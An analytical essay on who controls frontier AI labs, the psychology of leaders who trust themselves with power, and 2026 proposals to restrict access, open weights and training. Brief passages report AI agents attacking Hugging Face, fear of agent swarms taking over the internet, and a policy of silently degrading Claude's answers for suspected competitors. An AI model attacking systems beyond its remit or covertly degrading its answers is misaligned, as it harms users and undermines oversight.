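Anthropic made its most specific promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company sorted models by how dangerous their abilities could be and set out the safeguards each level required. If its models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready, it would pause training until they were. But in a 2024 version, it said it might lower its requirements if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards.

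The policy affected how Anthropic acted. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and filters against questions about biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model was capable enough to require them. A few days earlier it had narrowed the security standard, which no longer required it to protect the model's weights from some of the company's more sophisticated insiders. Anthropic still spent money and turned away some legitimate users to meet the remaining requirements, though a sceptic could say it had adjusted the standard to fit what it was able to do.

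On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the company replaced the policy. It dropped its promise to stop on its own whenever safeguards were missing, and promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It would consider delaying a model if the risk of catastrophe was significant and the company had a significant lead over its competitors.

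Anthropic's reasons were partly scientific, since tests had not clearly shown whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The company also thought it might be impossible for any single firm to meet the strictest security requirements without government help. Governments had also done less than it had hoped. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping while competitors continued wouldn't have helped anyone.

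Critics answered that this had been just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and used it to set itself apart. People may have joined the company, invested in it or argued for lighter regulation partly because they believed the promise. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw an early draft of the new policy. He told Time he liked its emphasis on openness but worried that, without a fixed point at which the company had to act, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for managing the risk were not keeping up with the models.

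The new condition also means that only a company with a significant lead would have to consider delaying, and the lead has kept changing hands. If every laboratory adopted the same rule, at most one of them would ever pause, and none would in a close race, which is when Armstrong and his co-authors would expect developers to take the greatest risks. Anthropic's critics still have to explain what a pause by one company would achieve in such a race. The best answer is probably that it would give governments and the public a costly, visible warning, which a risk report can't do.

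Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced it to keep the promise. Under the policy's terms, the company's board could change the policy after consulting the Trust. The Trust had chosen three of the six directors serving in February 2026. The change went through, and the company has not disclosed any objection from them.

### Who removed the limits when they became costly

Different people blocked or weakened the limits at each laboratory. DeepMind's owner refused to accept them. Staff and an investor reversed the OpenAI board's boldest use of its power, and OpenAI's leaders then tried to end the non-profit's control to satisfy investors. At Anthropic, the leaders themselves dropped the promise to pause, with the board's approval, and existing shareholders agreed to give the founders more votes.

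The role of OpenAI's staff is the most surprising, because many people had expected employees to be a check on their leaders. In 2023 the staff showed that a laboratory can't work without them, but they used that power to restore a chief executive. If Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, its trustees could one day face the same kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's directors, and this one wouldn't have to threaten to resign. Anthropic's employees might side with the trustees, particularly those who joined because they feared AI, but many of them now own shares worth a lot of money.

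The limit that outsiders could enforce held best. OpenAI's non-profit kept its control in 2025 because two attorneys general had authority over charities and were willing to use it. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general protects its mission in the same way. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public good. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so a few rich critics could buy enough shares to sue. However, courts give directors wide discretion over how they strike the balance.

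A limit can also matter without anyone invoking it. A chief executive may avoid a reckless decision because he expects his board to object. Such cases leave little trace, so the public record alone can't establish that the Trust and the OpenAI Foundation have no influence. Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unlimited use of Claude shows that its leaders will sometimes accept a large loss for a principle, but that refusal restrained the government rather than Anthropic's leaders. The company also chose the pause in releases that Amodei announced in November, which neither a rule nor the trustees had imposed.

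The view that safety concern mostly limits control is therefore only partly right. Safety-minded founders proposed limits that few other founders would have considered, usually before they could have known how much money and power they were giving up, so the limits are hard to dismiss as a pretence. But Altman and Anthropic's founders became more secure in their positions than they were when they accepted those limits, and neither the Trust nor OpenAI's Foundation has yet made a leader permanently give up something he badly wanted. Hassabis did lose a long fight over control, but he lost because Google owned his company.

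## What is known about the psychology of leaders who trust themselves with power

Psychology offers three explanations for why people who fear what AI could do in the wrong hands might end up keeping control of it themselves. People who want control may be more likely to start AI laboratories. Holding power may change people who never especially wanted it. Or people may reason as honestly as they can and still keep reaching conclusions that suit them.

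These explanations call for different remedies. Careful selection of leaders would help if the wrong people are applying, fixed terms would help if power changes people, and outside judges would help if the trouble is convenient reasoning. They also predict different careers:

| Explanation | Before a leader has much power | Once he has it |
|---|---|---|
| People who want control choose this work | He already resists anyone who could overrule him | Little changes |
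| Power changes people | He takes advice and accepts limits | He grows surer of himself and resists limits he once accepted |
| People reason towards what suits them | He favours rules that help newcomers | He favours rules that help whoever is ahead |

Leaders may fit more than one row. They may also change their minds for good reasons, since a rule that suits fifty researchers may not suit a company of thousands.

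### Who wants to run an AI laboratory

In nine studies published in 2016, the psychologist Joris Lammers and his colleagues found that people wanted power mainly to be free from other people's influence. Gaining independence satisfied their desire for power, while gaining influence over others did not. Much of the founders' behaviour seems to fit this pattern. Brockman wanted to get away from Musk, Amodei was tired of arguing with someone else's vision, and Hassabis spent years trying to get out of Google's control. But someone who gains independence by founding a frontier laboratory also gets to make decisions that affect everyone else.

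Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* shows a different kind of ambition. The interviewer told Altman that in OpenAI's history he saw "an incredibly ambitious young man" getting into position to build a transformative technology, and asked what motivated him personally. Altman answered that making AGI a force for good would be "one of the most exciting, interesting, impactful, positive things anybody could ever do". His answer was probably sincere, and it combines a wish to help with a wish to be the one who helped. Somebody with both wishes would find it hard to leave the work to a rival.

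Laboratory experiments can provide almost no evidence for or against this explanation. Experimenters assign power at random so that differences in who wanted it won't affect the results, whereas people do not become the head of OpenAI at random.

### What holding power does to people

The best-known experiments on power and confidence are in *Power and overconfident decision-making*, by Nathanael Fast and his colleagues. They made some people feel powerful by asking them to recall a time they had power, measured how much power others had at work, and gave a third group high- or low-power roles. Across five experiments, power made people overconfident, and their decisions lost them money. The effect vanished when people weren't thinking about their power.

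*Illusory Control* (Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues, 2008) found in three experiments that people who felt powerful thought they could influence things beyond their control. In one experiment, participants could roll a die themselves or let someone else do it. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll it, compared with 58% of the low-power group (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2008). If power makes people feel in control even of dice, a founder's feeling that AGI is safer in her hands is poor evidence that it is. She may still be right, because engineering, unlike rolling dice, depends on skill.

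These results may not be reliable. Another well-known study found that recalling an experience of power made people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated that study and nine others with students at 20 sites. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the replication as failed.

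Much of the problem is that samples are small. Psychologists often measure an effect with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. One experiment from 2012 found that people who felt powerful putted golf balls better, with a *d* of 0.71, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 1.38, so the true effect could have been very large or close to zero. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* adds that most participants in such research are Western students who get a little power for an hour. Altman has had a great deal of power for years, which could produce a much stronger effect or a different one.

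The most useful study for judging safety-minded leaders is *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012). The researchers used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to test whether power corrupts some people more than others, depending on their moral identity, meaning how important being fair, caring and generous is to their sense of who they are.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes an experiment with 102 students. Some wrote about a time they had felt powerful and others about an ordinary day. Each then took between zero and ten points from a pool of 500 that they supposedly shared with other people. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. The students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whether their moral identity was strong or weak. Among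 those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and students with a strong one took about 5.5.

Power moved students with strong and weak moral identities about one point in opposite directions. An experimenter who had equal numbers of each and hadn't measured moral identity would have found no effect. The survey of 173 adults showed a similar pattern. More assertive people were more likely to say they had cheated their employer in the past week if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one. DeCelles and her colleagues found that feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of their choices and made the others less aware of it.

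The pattern appeared in two quite different settings, and in 2001 Serena Chen and her colleagues had found something similar, with power making students selfish only if they already thought of relationships as exchanges. But detecting an effect that depends on a second trait takes a large sample, and 102 students is a small one. *An open review of Many Labs 3* warns that such effects are especially likely to be false positives when small studies report them. The evidence also relies partly on self-reports, since participants rated their own moral identity and the adults reported their own cheating.

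If DeCelles is right, power won't necessarily corrupt a founder who has built her life around preventing catastrophe, and it might make her more careful of other people. This is the best psychological support for the view that control is safer in careful hands. However, the study measured selfishness, and the danger with a safety-minded leader is more often overconfidence. She could take nothing for herself and still stake everyone's future on her own judgment. DeCelles didn't measure whether powerful people with a strong moral identity listen to objections, and Fast's experiments suggest they might not.

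Moral principles may also be less stable than the idea of moral identity implies. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, Van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) found that leaders with power over more followers used less principled moral reasoning, and that leaders better able to enforce their will acted more selfishly. Giurge and colleagues also criticised earlier research on power, partly because participants may guess what the experimenter expects and behave accordingly.

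### The "hubris syndrome"

In 2009, David Owen, a doctor who became Britain's foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that years of power with few constraints can cause a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They listed 14 symptoms and required at least three for a diagnosis, including at least one of the five they considered unique to the syndrome. One of those five is a leader's belief that his interests and his organisation's are identical. Another is being so sure that a course of action is morally right that he stops considering its cost or whether it will work. After reviewing a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, they thought that George W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair, among others, had shown the syndrome.

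One good reason to distrust that list is that readers can easily apply it to a particular AI executive. Owen and Davidson made the diagnoses themselves from biographies and public conduct, without independent raters or a comparison group of people who had held power for as long without developing symptoms. Owen had also spent years opposing Thatcher in Parliament. The syndrome isn't in psychiatry's standard manuals, and since 1973 the American Psychiatric Association has told its members not to diagnose public figures they haven't examined.

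Life stories have the same weakness even without a diagnosis. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* opens with Recep Tayyip Erdogan, who sold sesame bread as a teenager, became president of Turkey, and then saw his party work to extend his powers. Power may have changed him or let him do what he had always wanted, and his career would look the same from outside in either case. Writers also seldom choose as their example a president who left office when his term ended.

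### How sincere people reach conclusions that suit them

A leader doesn't need an unusual personality to think himself more trustworthy than his rivals, because nearly everyone thinks this way. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked online participants how well 30 traits described them and the average person. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their own trustworthiness at 6.1 on average and the average person's at 4.3.

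Some of that gap could be reasonable. People know much more about themselves than about strangers, so they might sensibly keep their ratings of strangers near the middle of the scale. To allow for this, Tappin and McKay reasoned that if most people see themselves as honest, someone who knows nothing else about a stranger should assume that the stranger is fairly like her. They calculated how much self-flattery this reasoning could justify and counted the rest as irrational.

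For moral traits, the irrational part made up more than nine-tenths of the gap. The effect was large (*d* = 1.11), and 90% of the 270 people in the main analysis showed it. For traits such as competence and determination, the corresponding *d* was 0.79. There was no irrational part for sociability, which people can check in themselves more easily than morality.

This matters for the decision to enter the AI race. A founder who thinks her rival is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe may have evidence for that, but she would probably feel morally superior to him even without it. Self-flattery this common would make the unilateralist's curse worse.

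Tappin and McKay point out that it can still make sense to underestimate strangers' morality, because trusting a cheat may do more harm than distrusting an honest person. For someone who believes that the wrong owner of AGI would become a dictator, the harm from misplaced trust would be extreme. Their study also doesn't show that people who feel morally superior behave worse. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent, with some studies finding no connection to behaviour and others finding that people who felt superior later behaved better.

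Flattering beliefs may also be useful. In 2011 the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more effectively. Someone who believes what he says avoids a liar's problems of remembering the truth, hiding his nerves and keeping his story straight, and others are more likely to forgive him if it turns out to be false. A founder who must persuade investors, recruits and governments that AI is safest with him would therefore benefit greatly from believing it.

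The evolutionary part of this theory is hard to test, but there is good evidence that people come to believe what they argue for. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign speakers to a side at random, so earlier opinions can't explain differences between the sides. Before the debate began, speakers had already moved towards believing the side they had to defend. A chief executive who has spent ten years arguing that his company must stay at the frontier has had far more practice. But he chose his side, so he may have believed this before he began arguing for it.

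Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, once said that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. "I could give you the usual arguments," Hinton replied, according to a passage quoted in *Book review*, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This is one anecdote, but it shows that a scientist can know the respectable arguments for his work and be moved by something else. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos were similarly candid, telling him they stayed out of curiosity.

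### Whether good deeds excuse bad ones

Moral licensing is the hypothesis that people feel freer to do something bad after doing something good. If the effect is real, it would be another way for well-meaning leaders to go wrong. A founder who had set up an independent trust, for example, might feel less need to defer to it.

The evidence for moral licensing has weakened as researchers have checked it. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) describes a 2015 review that combined the published studies and found an average effect size of *d* = 0.31. But journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect, which can inflate the average. Kuper and Bott used two methods to correct for this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* One reduced the effect to −0.05, which is practically zero, and the other reduced it to 0.18.

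Repeating the experiments has given mixed results. In a 2009 study, people who wrote about their own good qualities later gave less to charity. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports finding no such effect among 105 students, 150 students or 940 people online. Another classic study, from 2001, tested whether giving people a chance to show that they weren't prejudiced made them more willing to express a prejudiced preference. Ebersole and colleagues repeated it and found a smaller effect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) also repeated it, under a plan that reviewers had approved before any data were collected. The reviewing body titled its report *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*.

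The largest recent analysis, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), may explain the disagreement. It combined 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total. After correcting for publication bias, it estimated an effect of 0.51 when somebody was watching the participants and −0.01 when nobody was (on a measure very similar to *d*). This would mean that good deeds change what people think others will let them get away with more than they change how people see themselves.

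Chief executives do their good deeds in public, and moral licensing may be real for people whose good deeds are public. But the evidence for this comes from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways, and they mostly measured minor behaviour, such as making a small donation. It would be a mistake to use licensing to explain Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, or any other decision of that size.

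### Hassabis and the boy who saves humanity

*Book review* reports that Hassabis identifies strongly with Ender Wiggin, the hero of Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*. Ender is a brilliant child whom the military trains on a remote space station to command humanity's war against an alien species. According to Mallaby's biography, Hassabis partly modelled the secluded research centre he imagined on Ender's station. His identification with Ender may therefore have influenced his hope that a single team would build AGI.

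*Ender's Game* is also a strange choice of novel for anyone who wants to be trusted with power. The adults in charge lie to Ender, so he wipes out the aliens while believing that he is playing a training game. A reader could conclude that one gifted person must be ready to save everyone, or that such a person is dangerous even when he means well. We can't tell from Mallaby's biography which lesson shaped Hassabis's decisions at DeepMind.

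Hassabis also wanted to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did. The review suggests that he chose being a scientist over being Ender when he sold DeepMind to Google. He turned down a higher offer from Facebook because Zuckerberg seemed as excited about 3D printing as about AI, so money wasn't his only concern. But the sale gave him access to Google's computers, so it is weak evidence that he was willing to give up power for its own sake.

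In April 2026 he told an audience in London that he had a "gnawing feeling" that "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity" mattered much more than the commercial race (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). "I'm going to try," he said, but he added that DeepMind was "only one actor in this now". He sees himself as a steward of AGI but no longer expects to be the only one.

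Mallaby told the same audience that he was very confident Hassabis's values were good. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that being good to other people was very important to Hassabis's identity, and traced this to a fairly religious upbringing. That is almost exactly what DeCelles means by a strong moral identity, so by her findings, power should make Hassabis less selfish. But she measured moral identity with a questionnaire, whereas Mallaby relied on conversations with Hassabis and people around him. One of his examples was that Hassabis had been polite to a publisher who lectured him about AI at a children's party, which tells us little about how Hassabis would behave if nobody could overrule him.

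### Altman and the "ring of power"

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. According to Kotova's *The ring of power pushes insanity*, he published an essay the next day that also answered a New Yorker investigation in which former colleagues had called him a liar. In the essay he tried to explain why the leading AI companies had fought one another so bitterly.

His explanation was that "once you see AGI you can't unsee it". In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, he wrote that this creates a dynamic like that of the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* and "makes people do crazy things". By the ring he meant "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody would have the ring.

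Altman's theory that the ring makes everyone act strangely comes close to an admission from inside the industry that belief in AGI leads people to seek control. He has watched more fights over control than almost anyone, and the theory fits the 2017 emails, in which founders who all feared a dictator fought over who would be in charge. But he wrote it while defending himself against accusations of acting badly, and it makes his conduct easier to excuse. It also doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, since the ring could attract people who already wanted power, change those who got it, or give them a noble reason for keeping it.

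Altman called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". Infobae reports that he was not proud of his aversion to conflict, which he said had caused great pain to him and OpenAI, or of how he handled his clash with the board that dismissed him in 2023. He did not list a wish for power among his faults. In his account, Musk was the one who sought control of the company, and Altman was proud of having resisted him.

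At the TED conference in April 2025, an interviewer asked Altman about Musk's charge that the ring had corrupted him, an exchange discussed in *Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety*. Altman invited a comparison with other chief executives who had gained a lot of power. He also said he was sure he had changed in all sorts of ways but didn't feel any different. That was a fair answer, but a leader's own impression can't settle the matter, because someone whom power had slowly made overconfident would feel much the same.

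### What Musk and Amodei have said about themselves

Musk has been unusually specific about how much power he should have. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes, which he said was enough to be influential but not so much that shareholders couldn't overturn him. In October 2025 he told investors that he didn't want to build a "robot army" and then lose his influence over it, but that Tesla should still be able to fire him if he went insane.

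He had named the same 25% as his minimum at OpenAI in 2017, so he didn't make this up to justify his position at Tesla. He seems sincere in believing that he should be removable. Yet he held a large majority of the votes at SpaceX before it merged with xAI, so nobody could have outvoted him at the company where he builds frontier models if he had gone insane.

Amodei's public statements are the most modest. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he criticised AI leaders who talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". When CBS asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman to make such large decisions, he said that no one had and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and people making them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he included AI companies among the actors who might seize power.

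A year after the CBS interview, Anthropic's listing documents called its founders "distinctly equipped" to be stewards of the mission and gave them a majority of general votes. A person can consistently think that nobody should have this much power and that, as long as somebody must, it should be him and his colleagues. All three explanations would also lead him to that position.

### What would count as evidence

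Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader who mainly wants power would argue for keeping control 95% of the time, and that a leader who mainly wants safety would do so 60% of the time because she thinks the alternatives are worse. If we start out thinking either motive is equally likely, hearing a leader argue for control raises the chance that she mainly wants power from 50% to only about 61%. Suppose also that the safety-motivated leader would give up control at great sacrifice 20% of the time, and the power-motivated leader only 2% of the time. Starting again from 50%, seeing a leader do this would make us about 91% confident that she mainly wants safety.

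Giving up money doesn't show whether a leader wants control. Altman took no shares in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their holdings to charity. These large financial sacrifices make greed a poor explanation of their behavior, but Altman kept his job and the founders kept their votes. Anthropic's loss of its government contracts doesn't show whether its leaders want control either, because the company lost them for restraining the government, not itself.

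A leader would provide better evidence if he gave people he hadn't chosen the power to dismiss him, while he was winning and no investor or court was forcing him to, and left without resisting if they used it. Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 offer to make themselves easy to fire came fairly close, but Musk walked away and nobody found out whether they meant it. A leader could also write down in advance what would convince him that a rival should go first, and let outsiders judge whether it had happened. If he then changed his standards every time a rival came close to meeting them, the most likely explanation would be that he was reasoning toward the conclusion that suited him.

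Psychologists could learn more by studying less famous people. Large AI companies promote hundreds of managers a year. Researchers could measure all the candidates' confidence, moral identity and willingness to accept correction before the promotion decisions and again two years later, then compare those who narrowly won promotion with those who narrowly missed it. Differences between candidates and their colleagues at the start would suggest selection, while differences that emerged only after promotion would suggest an effect of power.

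## Whether safety rules and restricted access favour the largest laboratories

Safety measures can concentrate control across the industry even when the people responsible for them mean well. A start-up, for example, may be unable to use the best model or to afford the audits a new law requires. The measures most in dispute in 2026 limited who could use dangerous models, whether developers could publish weights, and what laboratories could train.

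### Who may use the most dangerous models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell to everyone. It gave the model to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic chose the organisations itself and wanted them to repair their code before attackers had an equally capable model.

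In September, OpenAI similarly restricted access to GPT-6 Astra after rating it the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber danger. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers chosen by OpenAI can use the model's full abilities.

Between those two releases, the American government made some of the decisions about access. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to government-vetted partners. It released the model to the public after talks and testing with the Commerce Department.

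In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. But he thinks it is a mistake to let a handful of private companies decide who works at the frontier and what research they may do there, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". He argues that more of the best researchers should be studying the dangers, because safety comes from finding and correcting errors in the open.

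Konwinski's best example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make Claude's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski's objection was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make", not that the company had decided badly. The policy is harder to defend than the limits on Mythos, since it protected Anthropic from competitors at least as directly as it protected anyone from harm.

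The security reply to Konwinski is that early access lets companies repair flaws before attackers get the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company needs 60 days to repair a flaw and attackers with a new model need ten days to find it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the attackers have 50 days to use the flaw. If the company gets the model 60 days early, they have none. Early access helps in this way whenever repairs take longer than attacks. This also explains why the first partners were mostly very large companies, whose software runs on billions of machines. A small security firm could still complain that two of its largest competitors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among the partners and it wasn't.

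A head start justifies delaying access by months, but not restricting it permanently. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models could have the same cyber abilities and pose far more serious biological and nuclear threats. But laboratories finish new models faster than that, so a series of temporary restrictions can create a lasting gap between what their own staff can use and what anyone else can.

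There are already signs of such a gap. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group, which they could do because Anthropic had chosen to tell them about the attack.

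Keeping such a model from the public may well be right, but it also leaves the laboratory with abilities that nobody outside can match or examine. The more dangerous the model, the stronger the case for withholding it and the greater the laboratory's advantage. Konwinski wants a research commons with its own computing power, public and philanthropic money, and access to the best models. He admits that its budget couldn't match those of the largest laboratories. It would at least let researchers study frontier models without joining a company that sells them.

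### Models that anyone can download

The US government could freeze Anthropic's models overnight because they run on machines the company controls. Nobody could have frozen Kimi K3 that way, because its Chinese developer, Moonshot, published the model's weights in July 2026.

Anthropic didn't sign an industry letter opposing restrictions on open weights, which is unsurprising given its policy proposals. In June it had asked for a government agency with the power to block a dangerous model or pull it from use, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. No agency can pull a model that thousands of people have copied, and a user with a copy can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's safety position on open weights also matches its business interest, as it does when the company keeps its own weights private.

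Even a rule that treats every developer alike could weigh more heavily on open models. Hassabis wants the same tests for all frontier models, "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". If a test considers how much harm a model could do after release, the developer of a closed model can point to filters, account checks and the option of switching it off. The developer of an open model can't rely on these safeguards, because users can remove the filters and avoid the other two. A closed model could therefore pass a test that an equally capable open model fails.

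Someone worried about misuse would say that the test was working, because the open model is harder to control. That could be true, and the test could still increase concentration by removing some of the cheapest competition to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Mistral, a French developer that publishes many of its models, accused some incumbents of using the moment to consolidate their position, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. Mistral has an obvious interest in this accusation, though that doesn't make it wrong. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

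As with DeepSeek, Moonshot's open weights spread the use of AI much more than its development. A bank with its own copy of Kimi K3 can keep using it even if a laboratory raises prices or closes the bank's account, but Moonshot could stop publishing its models. Restricting open weights would therefore mostly affect people who want to use a frontier model without depending on the company that made it, and would do little to change who can afford to train one.

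### Who could block a training run

Rules on releasing models leave a laboratory free to train any model and use it internally. This matters more as AI does more of the work of building its successors. During 2026, the proposals gradually shifted from regulating release towards regulating training.

Anthropic modelled its June framework on the Federal Aviation Administration, because an aircraft must pass inspection before it carries passengers. Hassabis preferred FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government regulator. In his July plan, laboratories would at first voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a developer would have to pass them before deploying a model in the United States.

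Independent experts would hold most of the seats on the body's board, with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew. But testing before release would miss a model that a laboratory trained and kept for itself. The body might also struggle to stay independent, since laboratories would fund it and most people able to test frontier models have worked at a laboratory.

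Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories issued a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among them.

Amodei (2026) took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed that laboratories give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian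 states. The evaluators could check and report, much as supervisors do inside some banks, but he didn't propose giving them the power to stop anything.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support the same day. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and companies would face no legal penalty for breaking it.

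On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for legislation on five matters: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of the frontier. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". But his plan would let regulators block the training or use of a model whose abilities passed certain thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, adds that the government would have to follow a defined administrative process.

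The speed limit would make a laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. With a 90-day wait, a laboratory that finished such a model every three months would always be doing this research with a model at least one generation old. The rule would probably hurt the leader most. If recursive self-improvement could put one company too far ahead for the others to catch up, slowing it would help them stay close.

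OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* asks for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each of the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, then:

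perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity. But developers divide text into pieces differently, and the score depends on which text they use, so someone would have to set a common test before a binding rule could use these scores. OpenAI doesn't say who would set it. Altman had described an international inspection agency to his staff in October, but the published proposal doesn't mention one.

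| Proposal | Who could block training | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | Nobody outright, though a standards body could coordinate a slowdown | None at first; later a condition of release in the United States |
| Amodei, September | The laboratories by agreement, until governments regulated them | None for voluntary steps; he also wanted regulation |
| White House accord, September | Each company, for its own models | None |
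| Amodei, November | A government regulator | Yes, if Congress passed a law |
| OpenAI, November | Not specified | Not specified |

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, set the condition that no handful of entities should control any such mechanism. The accord does not meet this condition, because six companies each supervise themselves. Hassabis's body would meet it only if its independent directors were independent in practice. An agency of the kind Amodei wants would take the decision away from the laboratories but give it to a single institution.

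### Why an agreed slowdown can look like a cartel

Laboratories could agree to slow down without waiting for Congress, but a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up markets, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. It is hard to say how they would treat a coordinated pause.

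A pause among rivals limits what they offer their customers, as a cartel does, and good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the defence that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The judges thought Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a private group couldn't argue that competition itself was dangerous.

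The features that would make a pause effective also make it legally riskier than a vague promise to be careful, which would be much less useful. Anthropic has said that a credible pause needs several leading laboratories to stop under the same conditions, check on each other, and agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. According to another Lawfare article, this looks like a detailed agreement among direct competitors about when to bring products to market.

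On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They say customers would get less for their money if rivals slowed down together, but they do not object to a company doing so by itself. They cite the executives' replies of 12 September and the employees' July statement as signs of coordination. Public expressions of support are weak evidence of an agreement, particularly as the companies kept releasing models.

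The plaintiffs' lawyer also said that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving agreements among powerful companies controlled its safety. He shares the fear of catastrophe but thinks such agreements would increase the danger rather than reduce it.

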